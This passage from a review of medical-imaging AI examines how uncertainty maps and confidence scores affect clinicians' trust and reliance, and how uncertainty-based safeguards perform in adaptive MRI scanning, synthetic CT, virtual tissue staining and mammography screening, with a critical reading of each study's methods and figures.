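| Oncologist | Median time per patient without the map | Time saved with the map | Confidence with the map | Found the map helpful |
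|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 minutes (own estimate) | None (own estimate) | No clear change | Yes |
| C | 4.5 minutes | 0.7 minutes | No clear change | Yes |
| D | 7.0 minutes | 1.0 minute | Lower | No |
| E | 6.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes | Higher | Yes |

The three oncologists who timed themselves worked 14% to 33% faster with the map. The oncologists' opinions of the map did not reliably match its effect. Oncologist D did not find it helpful, but worked faster with it and showed the largest change in ratings. With the map, the oncologists as a group were slightly less confident about the prostate and rated the AI's rectum contours slightly lower.

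The biggest change was in areas of low uncertainty, although the researchers had expected the map to draw attention to areas of high uncertainty. Where the standard deviation was below 0.1, the oncologists changed 50% fewer voxels of the prostate contour than they had without the map. There was no clear trend for the rectum.

It is hard to say whether this was an improvement, because the study had no independent record of the correct contours. Instead, it measured how much the oncologists changed the AI's contours. These were already very good by the oncologists' own standards, with a typical Dice score of 0.97 to 0.99 against their corrected versions (0 means two outlines don't overlap and 1 means they are identical). Many of the edits they skipped were probably small matters of judgement, and skipping those saves time at little risk.

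The same habit would be dangerous if the AI were wrong where the map showed little uncertainty. The ten versions had the same design, and any two of them shared about 89% of their training cases, so they could easily make the same mistake, and the map would not reveal it. One oncologist worried that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas.

Two cases show that an uncertainty map can lead an oncologist to edit a contour less or more, though nobody knows which version was right in either case. For one patient, an oncologist changed the AI's prostate contour noticeably without the map (a Dice score of 0.91 against the AI contour) but barely changed it with the map (0.98). For another, an oncologist extended the rectum contour to include an area of high uncertainty that the first contour had left out.

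The oncologists always used the map second, when they had more practice and had already seen every patient. Practice could explain some of the time saved. It explains the fall in prostate edits less convincingly, because the oncologists had just as much practice with the rectum, where edits did not fall similarly. But the study had only four participants and did not measure how much an oncologist's contours vary from one attempt to the next.

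For generated images, the areas an uncertainty map marks as low-uncertainty may therefore matter more than the areas it marks as high-uncertainty. An oncologist who wrongly trusts a blue (low-uncertainty) area can still notice that the contour cuts through the prostate. But if the model has removed a lesion from a blue area of a reconstruction, a radiologist who trusts that area can't see the error in the image.

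### More trust in good and bad output

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that physicians worked faster and trusted the AI more when they had an uncertainty map. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, an AI outlined infected tissue on MRI scans of the spine, and Monte Carlo dropout provided the map. Nine physicians, from residents to associate chief physicians, each assessed 30 cases, 15 with the map and 15 without.

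Average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose by 0.9 points among residents, 0.7 among attending physicians and 0.4 among associate chiefs. There were only three physicians at each level, so the differences between levels could reflect the individuals rather than their seniority.

The experiment did not test whether the physicians' judgements were correct. They rated the outlines and their trust in the AI, but did not correct the outlines or choose a treatment. Their ratings of outline quality rose from 3.4 to 3.7 with the map, although adding a map does not improve the outline. Some of that rise may come from differences between the cases, since each physician saw any given case only once, with or without the map.

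The researchers had the data to test whether the map raised trust in good outlines and lowered it in poor ones, as an ideal map would. They knew how accurate each AI outline was because a radiologist had drawn the infected areas by hand, and they chose the 30 cases so that a third had good outlines, a third medium and a third poor. But they report trust by seniority, not by outline quality, so the overall rise could include more trust in outlines that were badly wrong.

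The researchers do report that the map highlighted the faulty area in four of the five cases where the AI had clearly failed. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the physicians noticed the highlighted area or trusted the outline less because of it. The researchers also used the average uncertainty of each case to predict whether its outline was reliable. About one in ten of the cases that passed because their uncertainty was low had an unreliable outline.

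### Confidence scores in breast ultrasound

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) measured all four outcomes in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They recruited 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was correct about 81% of the time.

The clinicians went through five stages of ten images each, always in the same order:

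1. no AI
2. the AI's diagnosis
3. the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three options
4. the same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image
5. the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked separately.

The analysis compares images with a high or low (below 90%) confidence score to images with only an AI diagnosis. Low scores reduced trust by 0.16 points and agreement by 0.19 points on five-point scales, and clinicians took longer over those images. High scores raised trust by 0.10 points and agreement by 0.11, but neither change was statistically significant. The abstract's statement that high scores "substantially increased trust" is therefore too strong.

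Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high scores led to over-reliance, because the clinicians' accuracy fell. The size of this effect is unclear. They report a statistically significant fall of 1.5 percentage points with high scores and a non-significant fall of 8.7 points with low scores. For both to be true, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first, yet the estimates for high and low scores are almost equally precise for trust, agreement and time. The numbers make more sense if the paper has swapped the two effects, in which case accuracy fell by about 9 points with high scores and hardly changed with low ones.

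Even a fall of 9 points would not prove that the scores caused over-reliance, because the order of the stages was fixed. Clinicians made all their diagnoses without a score in the second stage and all those with a score in later stages. By then they had more practice, but they may also have been tired, and the images may have been harder. From the fourth stage on, they also saw the suspected tumour marked, which could have affected their decisions more than the score did. Their reported stress rose significantly when these marks first appeared.

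Clinicians might have spent longer on the images with low scores even without seeing the scores, because images with high AI uncertainty are often difficult for people too. To separate the effect of the score from that of the image's difficulty, researchers would need to show the same image with the score to some clinicians and without it to others.

The results still suggest that doubt affects clinicians more than reassurance does, since only low scores clearly changed trust and agreement. This seems to contradict the prostate experiment, where the biggest change was in areas of low uncertainty, but the difference may come from the tasks. A low score applies to the whole diagnosis and is hard to miss, while a map covers a large area that oncologists have to check voxel by voxel, and low uncertainty gives them a reason to skip most of it.

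### When the score is wrong

An uncertainty display can fail because clinicians ignore it or because they believe it when it is wrong. A small experiment in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) included both situations. Five medical experts looked at nine microscope images of blood cells, each with an AI's prediction of the cell type and an uncertainty score. Three predictions were right and had low uncertainty, three were wrong and had high uncertainty, and three were wrong but had low uncertainty.

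The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, and Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 12 responses were about predictions with low uncertainty. If all of them were, the experts would have accepted 80% of the wrong predictions with low uncertainty and none of those with high uncertainty. The fault would then lie with the score, not with how the experts used it. If the 12 responses were split evenly between low and high uncertainty, the experts would have accepted 40% of both kinds, and the score would have made no difference.

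The experiment also had no group that saw the predictions without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores reduced over-reliance. Even if the 30 responses were independent, the true rate could be from about 25% to 58%, but they came from only five people and six images.

The experts then saw an explanation highlighting the parts of the cell that had made the AI uncertain. This tended to increase their confidence in correct predictions and reduce it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed. In four responses, the experts became more confident in a wrong prediction, and each time they said this was because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image.

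This is a version of the double-counting problem that affected radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues. If an expert and an AI both find the same part of a cell hard to interpret, that shows the cell is difficult but doesn't make the AI's answer more likely to be right. Similarly, if an uncertainty map highlights a blurry area that a radiologist had already noticed, the radiologist could mistakenly trust the rest of the image more because the map seems to be working.

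### Percentages and frequencies

Some of these problems may depend on how a display presents uncertainty. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) compared several formats in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, an online experiment about skin cancer screening. The participants were members of the public, not clinicians. They judged photographs of 3 melanomas and 12 harmless moles, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about 12 of the 15.

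Each participant saw one of four versions, assigned at random. One showed only the AI's prediction. Two also showed its confidence as a percentage, one raw and one calibrated. Calibration adjusts the scores so that, for instance, predictions with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The last showed the calibrated confidence as a frequency, such as 9 out of 10 similar cases.

Calibrated percentages were no better than raw ones at helping people decide when to rely on the AI. Frequencies helped, and also reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The participants' first answers also mattered, because people were more willing to risk a false alarm than to miss a cancer.

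Cao and colleagues cite research in which physicians, like the public, misinterpreted health statistics, though doctors may still handle percentages better than the public does. They also describe an experiment in which people relied more on an AI after seeing any figure for its accuracy, even one no better than chance.

Frequencies would suit warnings about generated images. For the earlier detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity, a warning could read "About 1 in 6 scans like this one contains a harmful error", which is much easier to use than the two 90% figures. To justify that number, however, a hospital would need to know how often flagged scans are wrong, which it usually cannot check.

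Ranges of plausible values, such as those from conformal prediction, can be harder to understand. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 staff at a German hospital used AI forecasts of staff absences and demand for care. A shaded band around each forecast showed its 95% prediction interval, and a button opened a short explanation. The participants identified 94% of the days that required a change to the schedule. But when asked to identify the days on which the demand forecast was most certain, they found only 41% of them.

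The shaded bands also reduced their average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7, but did not significantly change their performance on the scheduling questions. Scheduling is very different from reading scans, and an uncertainty map uses colour rather than bands. Even so, professionals struggled to read the width of an interval with an explanation available, and a map based on conformal prediction shows that width.

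### Simple warnings and shaded maps

*Shades of Uncertainty* (Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues, 2026) compared binary and continuous displays of uncertainty, using an AI that predicts whether a person will develop cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease over the next two years. The AI presents its prediction as an image with a different colour for each stage of disease. In the binary version, a black bar at the edge meant high uncertainty. The continuous version kept the bar and made the colours darker and duller where the AI was less certain.

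The first experiment had 37 participants, mostly graduate students. They trusted individual predictions more with the binary version than with the continuous one (7.2 against 6.2 out of 10) and were more confident in their own decisions (8.7 against 6.8). But afterwards they rated the AI as more reliable with the continuous version (6.9 against 4.9). Some found the duller colours vague or noisy, while others thought the binary version made it easy to be overconfident. The confidence figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives the same two averages for a separate comparison of how much participants knew about the model.

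The second experiment involved ten experts in neurology, brain imaging and dementia research. They too were more confident in their decisions with the binary version. They trusted highly uncertain predictions more with the continuous version, which Reyes and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust. This interpretation is questionable, because clearly showing that a prediction is highly uncertain should usually make people trust it less. The experts may have meant that they trusted the system, rather than the prediction, more because it showed the uncertainty.

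The experts' overall ratings strongly favoured the continuous version over the binary one, but they may show only which format the experts preferred, not how much they trusted either. Technical competence, for example, scored 8.4 out of 10 for the continuous version and 1.6 for the binary version. The two averages add up to exactly 10 for all four aspects of trust that the researchers measured, and each pair has the same standard deviation. This would happen if the experts had placed each answer on a single scale running from one format to the other.

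The experts saw each patient twice, once in each format, without being told that the cases were repeated. They changed their decision in 23 of 66 comparisons, or about a third. This suggests that the format can affect decisions, but some experts would probably have changed their minds even if they had seen the same format twice. Neither experiment included a version that did not show uncertainty, and the paper does not report which decisions were correct.

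A binary warning on a generated image is quick to read and supports a firm decision, but it does not distinguish a slightly doubtful scan from a very doubtful one. A shaded map shows the degree of doubt but may make readers hesitate even when the image is sound. These experiments do not show that either format leads clinicians to better decisions.

### How to detect appropriate reliance

To find out whether a display improves appropriate reliance, researchers need to count responses to right and wrong AI output separately. An invented example shows why other measures can mislead. Suppose that clinicians answer yes-or-no questions with help from an AI. If they follow the AI they give its answer, and if they override it they give the opposite one. Let *A* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* the share of its right answers that they follow, and *w* the share of its wrong answers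 that they follow. Then

agreement = *Ar* + (1 − *A*)*w*

correct decisions = *Ar* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *w*)

The table compares two possible displays with no display.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Agreement, AI 80% right | Correct decisions, AI 80% right | Correct decisions, AI 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 70% | 50% | 66% | 66% | 60% |
| Reassuring display | 85% | 65% | 81% | 75% | 60% |
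| Informative display | 75% | 30% | 66% | 74% | 72.5% |

The reassuring display makes clinicians accept more of the AI's output, whether it is right or wrong. They would probably report more trust and work faster. They also make more correct decisions, but only because the AI is usually right. If the AI is right only half the time at another hospital, this gain in correct decisions disappears.

The informative display helps clinicians tell right AI answers from wrong ones, so it remains useful when the AI gets worse. This advantage appears only when agreement is measured separately for right and wrong answers. A study that measured only overall agreement would find no effect, and one that measured only correct decisions at the first hospital would slightly favour the reassuring display.

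Few of the experiments could detect it.

| Experiment | What researchers compared | Did they check responses against the truth? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate contours | Same cases, without the map and then with it | No | No independent contours |
| Spinal tuberculosis | Different cases with and without the map | No | No results by outline quality |
| Breast ultrasound | Earlier stage without scores, later stages with them | Yes | Fixed order |
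| Blood cells | Scores alone, then scores with explanations | Yes | No version without scores |
| Alzheimer's predictions | Two formats | No | No version without uncertainty |
| Skin lesions | Four randomly assigned versions, one without uncertainty | Yes | Participants were not clinicians |

The skin lesion experiment has the best design for this purpose because it randomly assigned participants to the versions and had everyone judge the same photographs. Its weakness, apart from the participants, is that the AI was wrong about only three of the photographs, so any estimate of over-reliance depends heavily on those three.

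Such experiments need many clinicians because each one sees only a few wrong AI answers. If a change to the display cut the share of wrong answers that clinicians follow from 50% to 30%, researchers would need about 90 responses to wrong answers for each version of the display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each clinician saw 3 wrong answers in 15 cases, that would take 30 clinicians per version. In practice it would take more, because responses from the same person or about the same image tend to be similar. Most of the experiments in this section had ten clinicians or fewer.

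If only 2% of scans contained an error, as in the earlier rescan example, collecting 90 responses to faulty scans would take about 4,500 readings per version. Researchers therefore have to include far more errors than clinicians normally see, as they did in the experiments on wrong AI output.

A similar experiment with generated images is possible. Researchers could use AI reconstructions of deliberately incomplete MRI data, as they do when they test uncertainty estimates, so that they would know which details were false. They would need four kinds of cases:

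- sound images with low uncertainty
- sound images with high uncertainty
- faulty images with high uncertainty
- faulty images with low uncertainty.

Radiologists would see each image with or without its uncertainty map, assigned at random, and decide what to report and whether to ask for a repeat scan.

The two groups with high uncertainty would show how often readers act on true warnings and how often they act on false ones. These two rates largely determine whether a display is better than automatic rescanning, and the earlier example used invented values for them (60% and 30%). The blood-cell experiment could not provide both rates because it included no correct predictions with high uncertainty. The faulty images with low uncertainty would show how often a reassuring map makes radiologists miss an error they would otherwise have caught.

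## Tests of safeguards that act on uncertainty

Researchers can test a safeguard without recruiting clinicians. They take cases for which they know the true image or diagnosis, let the software decide what to do with each one, and count how often it decides correctly. They have done this for MRI scans that continue until uncertainty is low, synthetic CT, computer-stained tissue and mammograms. All the tests used stored data, so none of the safeguards affected a patient's care.

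### Scanning until uncertainty is low

An accelerated MRI scan normally collects a fixed share of k-space, however easy or hard the patient is to image. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024), in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction*, propose collecting the data in rounds instead. They simulated this with knee scans from fastMRI and a classifier that looks for a torn meniscus:

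1. The scanner collects a sixteenth of the full k-space data.
2. A generative model produces 32 plausible images from the data.
3. The classifier gives each image a probability of a tear.
4. Conformal prediction turns the 32 probabilities into an interval.
5. If the interval is narrower than 0.1, the scan stops. Otherwise the scanner collects more data, up to an eighth, a quarter, a half and finally all of k-space, and the software repeats steps 2 to 4 each time.

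At the chosen error rate of 1%, the interval should contain the classifier's answer for the full scan 99% of the time. It therefore measures how much the missing data could change the answer, not whether the answer is right. If the classifier would miss a tear even on a full scan, the interval can still be narrow and the scan can still stop early.

In one version, the interval is

mean of the 32 probabilities ± *q* × their standard deviation

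where *q* comes from calibration scans. Suppose that *q* is 3, the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.04. The interval runs from 0.18 to 0.42, so the scan continues. If the standard deviation falls to 0.01 in the next round and *q* stays the same, the interval is only 0.06 wide and the scan stops.

Wen and colleagues compared this version with one based on quantiles of the 32 probabilities and one that gives every image an interval of the same width.

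| Type of interval | Average acceleration | Share of full data collected | Intervals containing the full-scan answer | Largest error per knee, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for every image | 2.0 | 50% | 99.1% | 0.032 |
| Based on standard deviation | 5.2 | 19% | 99.2% | 0.020 |
| Based on quantiles | 6.8 | 15% | 98.7% | 0.044 |

The last column shows how far the middle of the interval was from the full-scan answer in the worst slice of each knee. When the interval had the same width for every image, no scan could stop before collecting half the data. The other two versions needed 61% and 70% less data than that, because most images passed earlier. The version based on standard deviation also collected all the data for a few difficult images, where a fixed protocol would have stopped early.

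The savings are less certain than they look because the test set contained only eight knees and the fixed-width version used a different reconstruction network from the other two. The simulation also let scanning stop separately for each slice. A scanner that collects all the slices of a knee together would have to continue until the most difficult one passed, which would reduce the savings.

The method shows how an automated safeguard can use information that a display would hide. An uncertainty map can look the same whether the 32 images differ in how they show the tear or only in their noise, but the classifier's outputs vary much more in the first case. The computation takes about 0.4 seconds per slice, which is fast enough to run during a scan. But Wen and colleagues describe the method as not ready for clinical use, because clinical studies would have to determine which classifier,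 width limit and error rate to use.

### The problem with checking repeatedly

In this protocol, the 99% guarantee applies to each round separately but not to the round in which the scan stops, as the same researchers point out in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025).

An invented example with a 10% error rate shows the difference. Suppose that in the first round, 200 of 1,000 patients get narrow intervals, half of them wrong, and the other 800 get wide intervals, all of them right. Only 100 of the 1,000 intervals are wrong, so the first round meets its guarantee, but the scan stops for exactly the 200 patients whose intervals are unreliable. The second round may also be wrong for 100 patients, who could all be among the 800 still being scanned. Then 200 patients, or 20%, end up with a wrong interval, and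 each further round can add another 10%.

Calibrating the rounds together solves this by making the intervals from every round contain the true value in at least 90% of patients. This holds whichever round ends the scan. For each calibration scan, the software ranks the error in every round against errors from a separate set of scans and keeps the worst rank. It then makes the intervals wide enough to cover that worst rank in 90% of the calibration scans. Wider intervals take longer to shrink below the limit, so the correction reduces the time saved.

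Looking for several diseases at once creates the same problem. If five intervals are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time. A simple remedy is to require each interval to be right 97.9% of the time, since 0.979 to the fifth power is about 0.9. But the errors are not independent, because one poor reconstruction can spoil several answers. In a test with five knee findings at eightfold acceleration, the simple remedy made all five intervals right in 93.4% of images against a target of 90%, so its intervals were wider than necessary. Calibrating the five intervals jointly achieved this in 90.0% of images.

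Wen and colleagues then tested the repeated checks. In one simulation, the scan stopped when a conformal bound showed that image quality was good enough. Calibrating each round separately allowed faster scans but fell short of the target coverage, which joint calibration met. In another, the scan stopped only when the intervals for two to five knee findings were all narrow. Joint calibration again met the target, but the average acceleration fell as the number of findings rose.

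The time saved therefore depends on how narrow the clinical question is. A radiologist reading a knee scan looks for many more than five things, and even five findings over five rounds require 25 intervals to be correct at the same time. The test was also easier than real use because the researchers randomly divided 2,188 slices from only 100 scans, so images of the same knee could appear in both the calibration and test sets.

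### Stopping when a measurement is precise enough

*CUTE-MRI* (Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to two measurements that doctors already use. One is the volume of cartilage behind the kneecap, which helps track osteoarthritis. The other is the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's left ventricle pumped out with each beat. The software generates 20 images, outlines the cartilage or ventricle in each and calculates the measurement. It ends the scan when a calibrated 90% interval is narrower than 0.5 cubic centimetres for cartilage or 15% for the ejection fraction. It first checks this at 32-fold acceleration and last at fourfold.

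They also ran the system without calibration, using the standard deviation of the measurements directly.

| | Cartilage, uncalibrated | Cartilage, calibrated | Ejection fraction, uncalibrated | Ejection fraction, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceleration at the stopping point | 32 | 4.35 | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| Average error | 0.91 cm³ | 0.42 cm³ | 16.5% | 5.9% |
| Intervals containing the true value | 17.6% | 61.1% | 20.0% | 85.7% |

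Without calibration, every knee scan stopped at the first check, after collecting 1/32 of the data. An overconfident stopping rule makes the image worse by ending the scan sooner, whereas displaying an overconfident estimate leaves the image unchanged. A hospital could limit the damage by requiring every scan to collect a minimum amount of data.

Calibration made the measurements much more accurate, but mainly by making the scans longer. The average knee acceleration was 4.35 and the lowest option was 4, so about nine in ten scans must have run to the last check. A fixed fourfold scan would have taken only slightly longer and needed no uncertainty estimate. The heart scans are better evidence that the rule can adapt to the patient.

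Coverage also stayed below the 90% target. For the heart, this is partly because Fischer and colleagues had only five patients for calibration. A 90% conformal interval uses the calibration error at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, when the *n* errors are sorted from smallest to largest. With five patients, that is the sixth error, which does not exist. Five patients can support a guarantee of 83% at most. The 85.7% coverage is also very uncertain because the test set had only ten heart patients. It equals six out of seven, so it may not include all ten.

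The knee result is more worrying because the interval missed the true volume in 14 of 36 knees, although ten calibration cases are just enough to guarantee 90% coverage. Repeated checking can explain little of this, since nearly all the scans ended in the same round. Fischer and colleagues suspect a distribution shift between the calibration and test knees, even though both came from the same public collection. If they are right, coverage could drop further at a new hospital.

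They acknowledge that reaching 90% coverage would require wider intervals, which would make most scans run to the end. They think the solution is a model that makes smaller errors, because better calibration can only show how large the errors are.

### Checks on synthetic CT

If a synthetic CT is poor because the model's training data included no similar patients, scanning a little longer won't improve it, but a safeguard can stop the image from reaching the treatment planner. Van Harten, Wolterink and colleagues (2019) tested an early version of such a safeguard for radiotherapy of the head in *Automatic Online Quality Control of Synthetic CTs*. They trained three CycleGANs to convert MRI into CT, each on slices cut in a different direction. At each voxel, the synthetic CT uses the median of the three values, and the uncertainty is the largest difference between any two. The average uncertainty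 within the head gives a single score.

The score is in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT brightness scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. It averaged 135 HU for 20 scans like those used in training and 202 HU for 34 scans of healthy volunteers taken on another manufacturer's scanner. The two groups' scores did not overlap, so a suitable threshold would have stopped all 34 unfamiliar scans and none of the familiar ones. The score averaged 144 HU for scans taken on the original scanner after the patient had received a contrast agent, and it did not distinguish many of these from the familiar scans.

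The 100% detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers did not fix a threshold in advance and test it on new scans. The volunteers also had no real CTs to show whether their synthetic CTs were bad enough to reject. In the two groups with real CTs, higher scores went with larger errors. The contrast scans had errors similar to those of the ordinary scans, so passing many of them was probably correct.

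Like other ensembles, this one misses any mistake that all its networks make, as van Harten and colleagues note. Cutting the slices in different directions should make shared mistakes rarer, but the networks still learned from the same 30 patients.

Zaffino, Raggio and colleagues (2024) argue in *Toward Closing the Loop in Image-to-Image Conversion in Radiotherapy* that the model that makes an image should not also assess it, because a failed conversion may come with an unreliable uncertainty estimate. They trained separate networks to estimate the error of a single synthetic CT slice, defined as its average difference from the real CT, which is available only during training. The first network assigns the slice to one of four error classes, and a second network, specific to that class, estimates the error in HU.

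The tool's estimates were typically within 4 HU of the true error for 33 head and neck patients whose synthetic CT came from cone-beam CT, and within 6 HU for 27 whose synthetic CT came from MRI. Zaffino and colleagues say that deviations this small would not affect the calculated radiation dose.

But the errors did not vary much between slices. The class boundaries, which divide the slices into quarters by error, were 27, 32 and 42 HU for cone-beam CT and 47, 54 and 68 HU for MRI. A tool that guessed the middle boundary for every slice would therefore have had a typical deviation of between 5 and 10 HU for cone-beam CT and between 7 and 14 HU for MRI. The networks did better than this, but possibly not by much.

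The evaluation is even less informative about gross failures, which matter most for a safeguard. Zaffino and colleagues capped both the true and the predicted errors, at 70 HU for cone-beam CT and 100 HU for MRI, so a slice with an error of 300 HU counted the same as one just above the cap.

The tool colours each slice according to its predicted error, and the clinician decides whether to use the synthetic CT. The researchers set no error limit for rejecting images and report no detection rate. Turning the tool into an automated safeguard would require choosing a limit and testing how many harmful images it stops. The separate networks can also miss an error that looks normal, because they receive only the synthetic CT. Giving them the original MRI as well might help.

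### Checks on computer-stained tissue

The most striking detection rates for hallucinations come from studies in pathology. Pathologists usually dye a thin slice of tissue before they look at it under a microscope. In virtual staining, a model takes an image of undyed tissue and generates an image of how it would look dyed. The model can hallucinate by adding cells that are not there or leaving out cells that are.

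*Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a check called AQuA, which needs no dyed slice for comparison. One model converts the virtual stain back into an image of undyed tissue, and the staining model converts that into a virtual stain again. Repeating this cycle several times enlarges small faults, which makes them easier to detect. A group of classifiers then scores the whole series of images, and AQuA rejects the original virtual stain if the score does not meet a threshold.

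Unlike the synthetic CT tests, the AQuA study properly tested a fixed threshold. The researchers chose the threshold for kidney tissue (0.5253) on one set of images and tested it on about 2,100 others. AQuA classified 99.8% of them correctly and caught 99.8% of the bad ones. On about 2,400 images of lung tissue, with a threshold of 0.6263, it classified 97.8% correctly and caught 99.5% of the bad ones.

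The study also compared AQuA with three pathologists who could not see the dyed slices. Of 127 kidney images on which the pathologists agreed, 66 came from well-trained staining models and 61 from poorly trained ones. AQuA accepted all of the first group and rejected all of the second. The pathologists accepted some of the images from poorly trained models, including two in which several cell nuclei were missing. This is direct evidence that experts can overlook realistic errors in generated images and that software can detect them. It supports automatic action over human inspection alone, but the pathologists were not shown an uncertainty estimate, which might have alerted them to the errors.

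However, the "bad" images in this test were all the images from poorly trained models, most of which the researchers had created by ending training early. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (Oh et al., 2024) objects that well-trained models hallucinate too. A hospital would use only a well-trained model, so it needs a check that can find the occasional bad image among that model's good ones. AQuA's accuracy does not show whether it can do this, because the test counted every image from a well-trained model as good.

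One example of the problem is a lung image, generated by a well-trained model, that consisted almost entirely of red blood cells. The pathologists rejected it. AQuA accepted it, probably because its training images contained few like it, and this counted as correct under the test's labels.

The labels are better suited to checking the staining model itself, a use that Huang and colleagues also tested. AQuA scores several images from one model and uses the average to determine whether the model is fit for use. In a test with 60 models, it correctly separated the 20 good ones from 20 that had stopped training early and 20 that had learned from too little data. AQuA's own training had not included the last kind of failure. A hospital could run such a check after changing its microscope or its way of preparing tissue.

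Oh and colleagues propose a stricter test. They rank a model's images from most to least doubtful, remove more and more of the doubtful ones, and measure how much closer the remaining images are to the real stain. If *A* is the average quality over all the possible cut-offs, the score is

(*A* with the check − *A* with random removal) / (*A* with perfect removal − *A* with random removal)

The score depends on how well a check finds bad images, whatever their source, with 0 for a useless check and 1 for a perfect one. By default, though, Oh and colleagues judge image quality with general measures such as PSNR and SSIM, which can miss small false details.

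One safeguard compares the staining model's internal activity with a library of activity recorded while it produced good images. In experiments, staining models that hallucinated less were not always easier to check. A hospital choosing between two products would therefore need to know both how often each one makes errors and how reliably a safeguard detects them.

They also found that unfamiliar input and hallucination don't always occur together. Their staining models handled many unfamiliar images well and sometimes failed on familiar ones. A safeguard that rejects everything unfamiliar would therefore stop many good images and still pass some bad ones. This is a reason to be careful with the synthetic CT result, in which the three networks perfectly recognised scans from another manufacturer.

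### Letting AI decide only when it is certain

The clearest test of routing cases by uncertainty comes from breast cancer screening, though it used AI to diagnose from real mammograms rather than to generate images. In the Netherlands, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues used past examinations to test a system in which AI decides alone when it is certain and the two radiologists read the rest. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that they used half of 41,469 examinations from 15,522 women to choose the thresholds and the other half to test the system.

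The AI produces a score for the probability of cancer and a measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above its threshold, the examination goes to the radiologists, whatever the cancer score. If it is below, the cancer score alone determines whether to recall the woman for further tests. Of the eight uncertainty measures the researchers tried, the best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious area. For a probability *p*, the entropy is

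*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when the probability *p* is 50% and about 0.14 when *p* is 2% or 98%. The system therefore counts as certain whenever *p* is close to 0% or 100%, even if that probability is wrong.

| | Two radiologists | AI when certain, radiologists otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.7 |
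| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Radiologists would have had 38% fewer examinations to read, with almost no change in recalls or detected cancers. The AI also separated women with cancer from those without more accurately when it was certain, with an area under the curve of 0.96 for certain cases and 0.87 for uncertain ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, describes two alternatives that did worse. When the AI decided every case alone and had to find as many cancers as the radiologists, it recalled 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice as many as they did. When the system ignored uncertainty and sent radiologists only the examinations with the highest cancer scores, they had to read 91.1% of the examinations to keep recall and detection at the usual level. The system therefore saved radiologists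 a lot of work only when it used the uncertainty estimate.

The system would have missed one cancer that the screening programme found. The patient was a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. The AI gave her mammogram a cancer score of 30 out of 100 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain, so no radiologist would have read it. One of the two radiologists who originally read it had also judged it normal, and the programme recalled her only after further review. Two other women with cancer had AI scores of 40 and 44, also too low for a recall, but the uncertainty was 0.86 and 0.98, so the system would have sent their mammograms to radiologists.

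The half of the data used for testing contained only about 180 cancers, so a single miss does not rule out a small drop in detection that a larger study could find.

The system also recalls some women without a radiologist, and these would have made up 19% of the women recalled. Verboom says most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. This would take very little work, because 19% of 23.7 recalls per 1,000 women is about 4.5. But radiologists could then dismiss correct recalls, and in the ScreenTrustCAD trial they decided against recalling most of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

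For AI-generated images, the most useful part of this result is the principle of sending only uncertain cases to people, since the numbers are unlikely to carry over. Referral worked in this study because radiologists reading the same mammograms found more cancers than the AI in the uncertain cases. With a generated image, a better reading is often not enough, and the radiologist needs other images or a new scan.

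In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom said that the numbers would probably differ for screening programmes in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, but that the method should still be useful.

### What stored scans cannot show

Simulated MRI scans take every round of data from the same complete scan, but in a real scan the patient may move between rounds, so the new data may not match the old. The simulations also assume that the scanner can wait a few seconds for the software to finish, or keep scanning in the meantime. These problems may be solvable, but an experiment on stored data cannot show how often they would cause the safeguard to stop the scan too early.

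Stored data also tend to resemble the data used for calibration. Verboom's mammograms all came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, and the most recent were from 2018. AQuA's tests covered two organs. A scanner upgrade or a new group of patients could change how often a safeguard is wrong, and the hospital might not notice, because a safeguard gives no warning when it wrongly passes an image.

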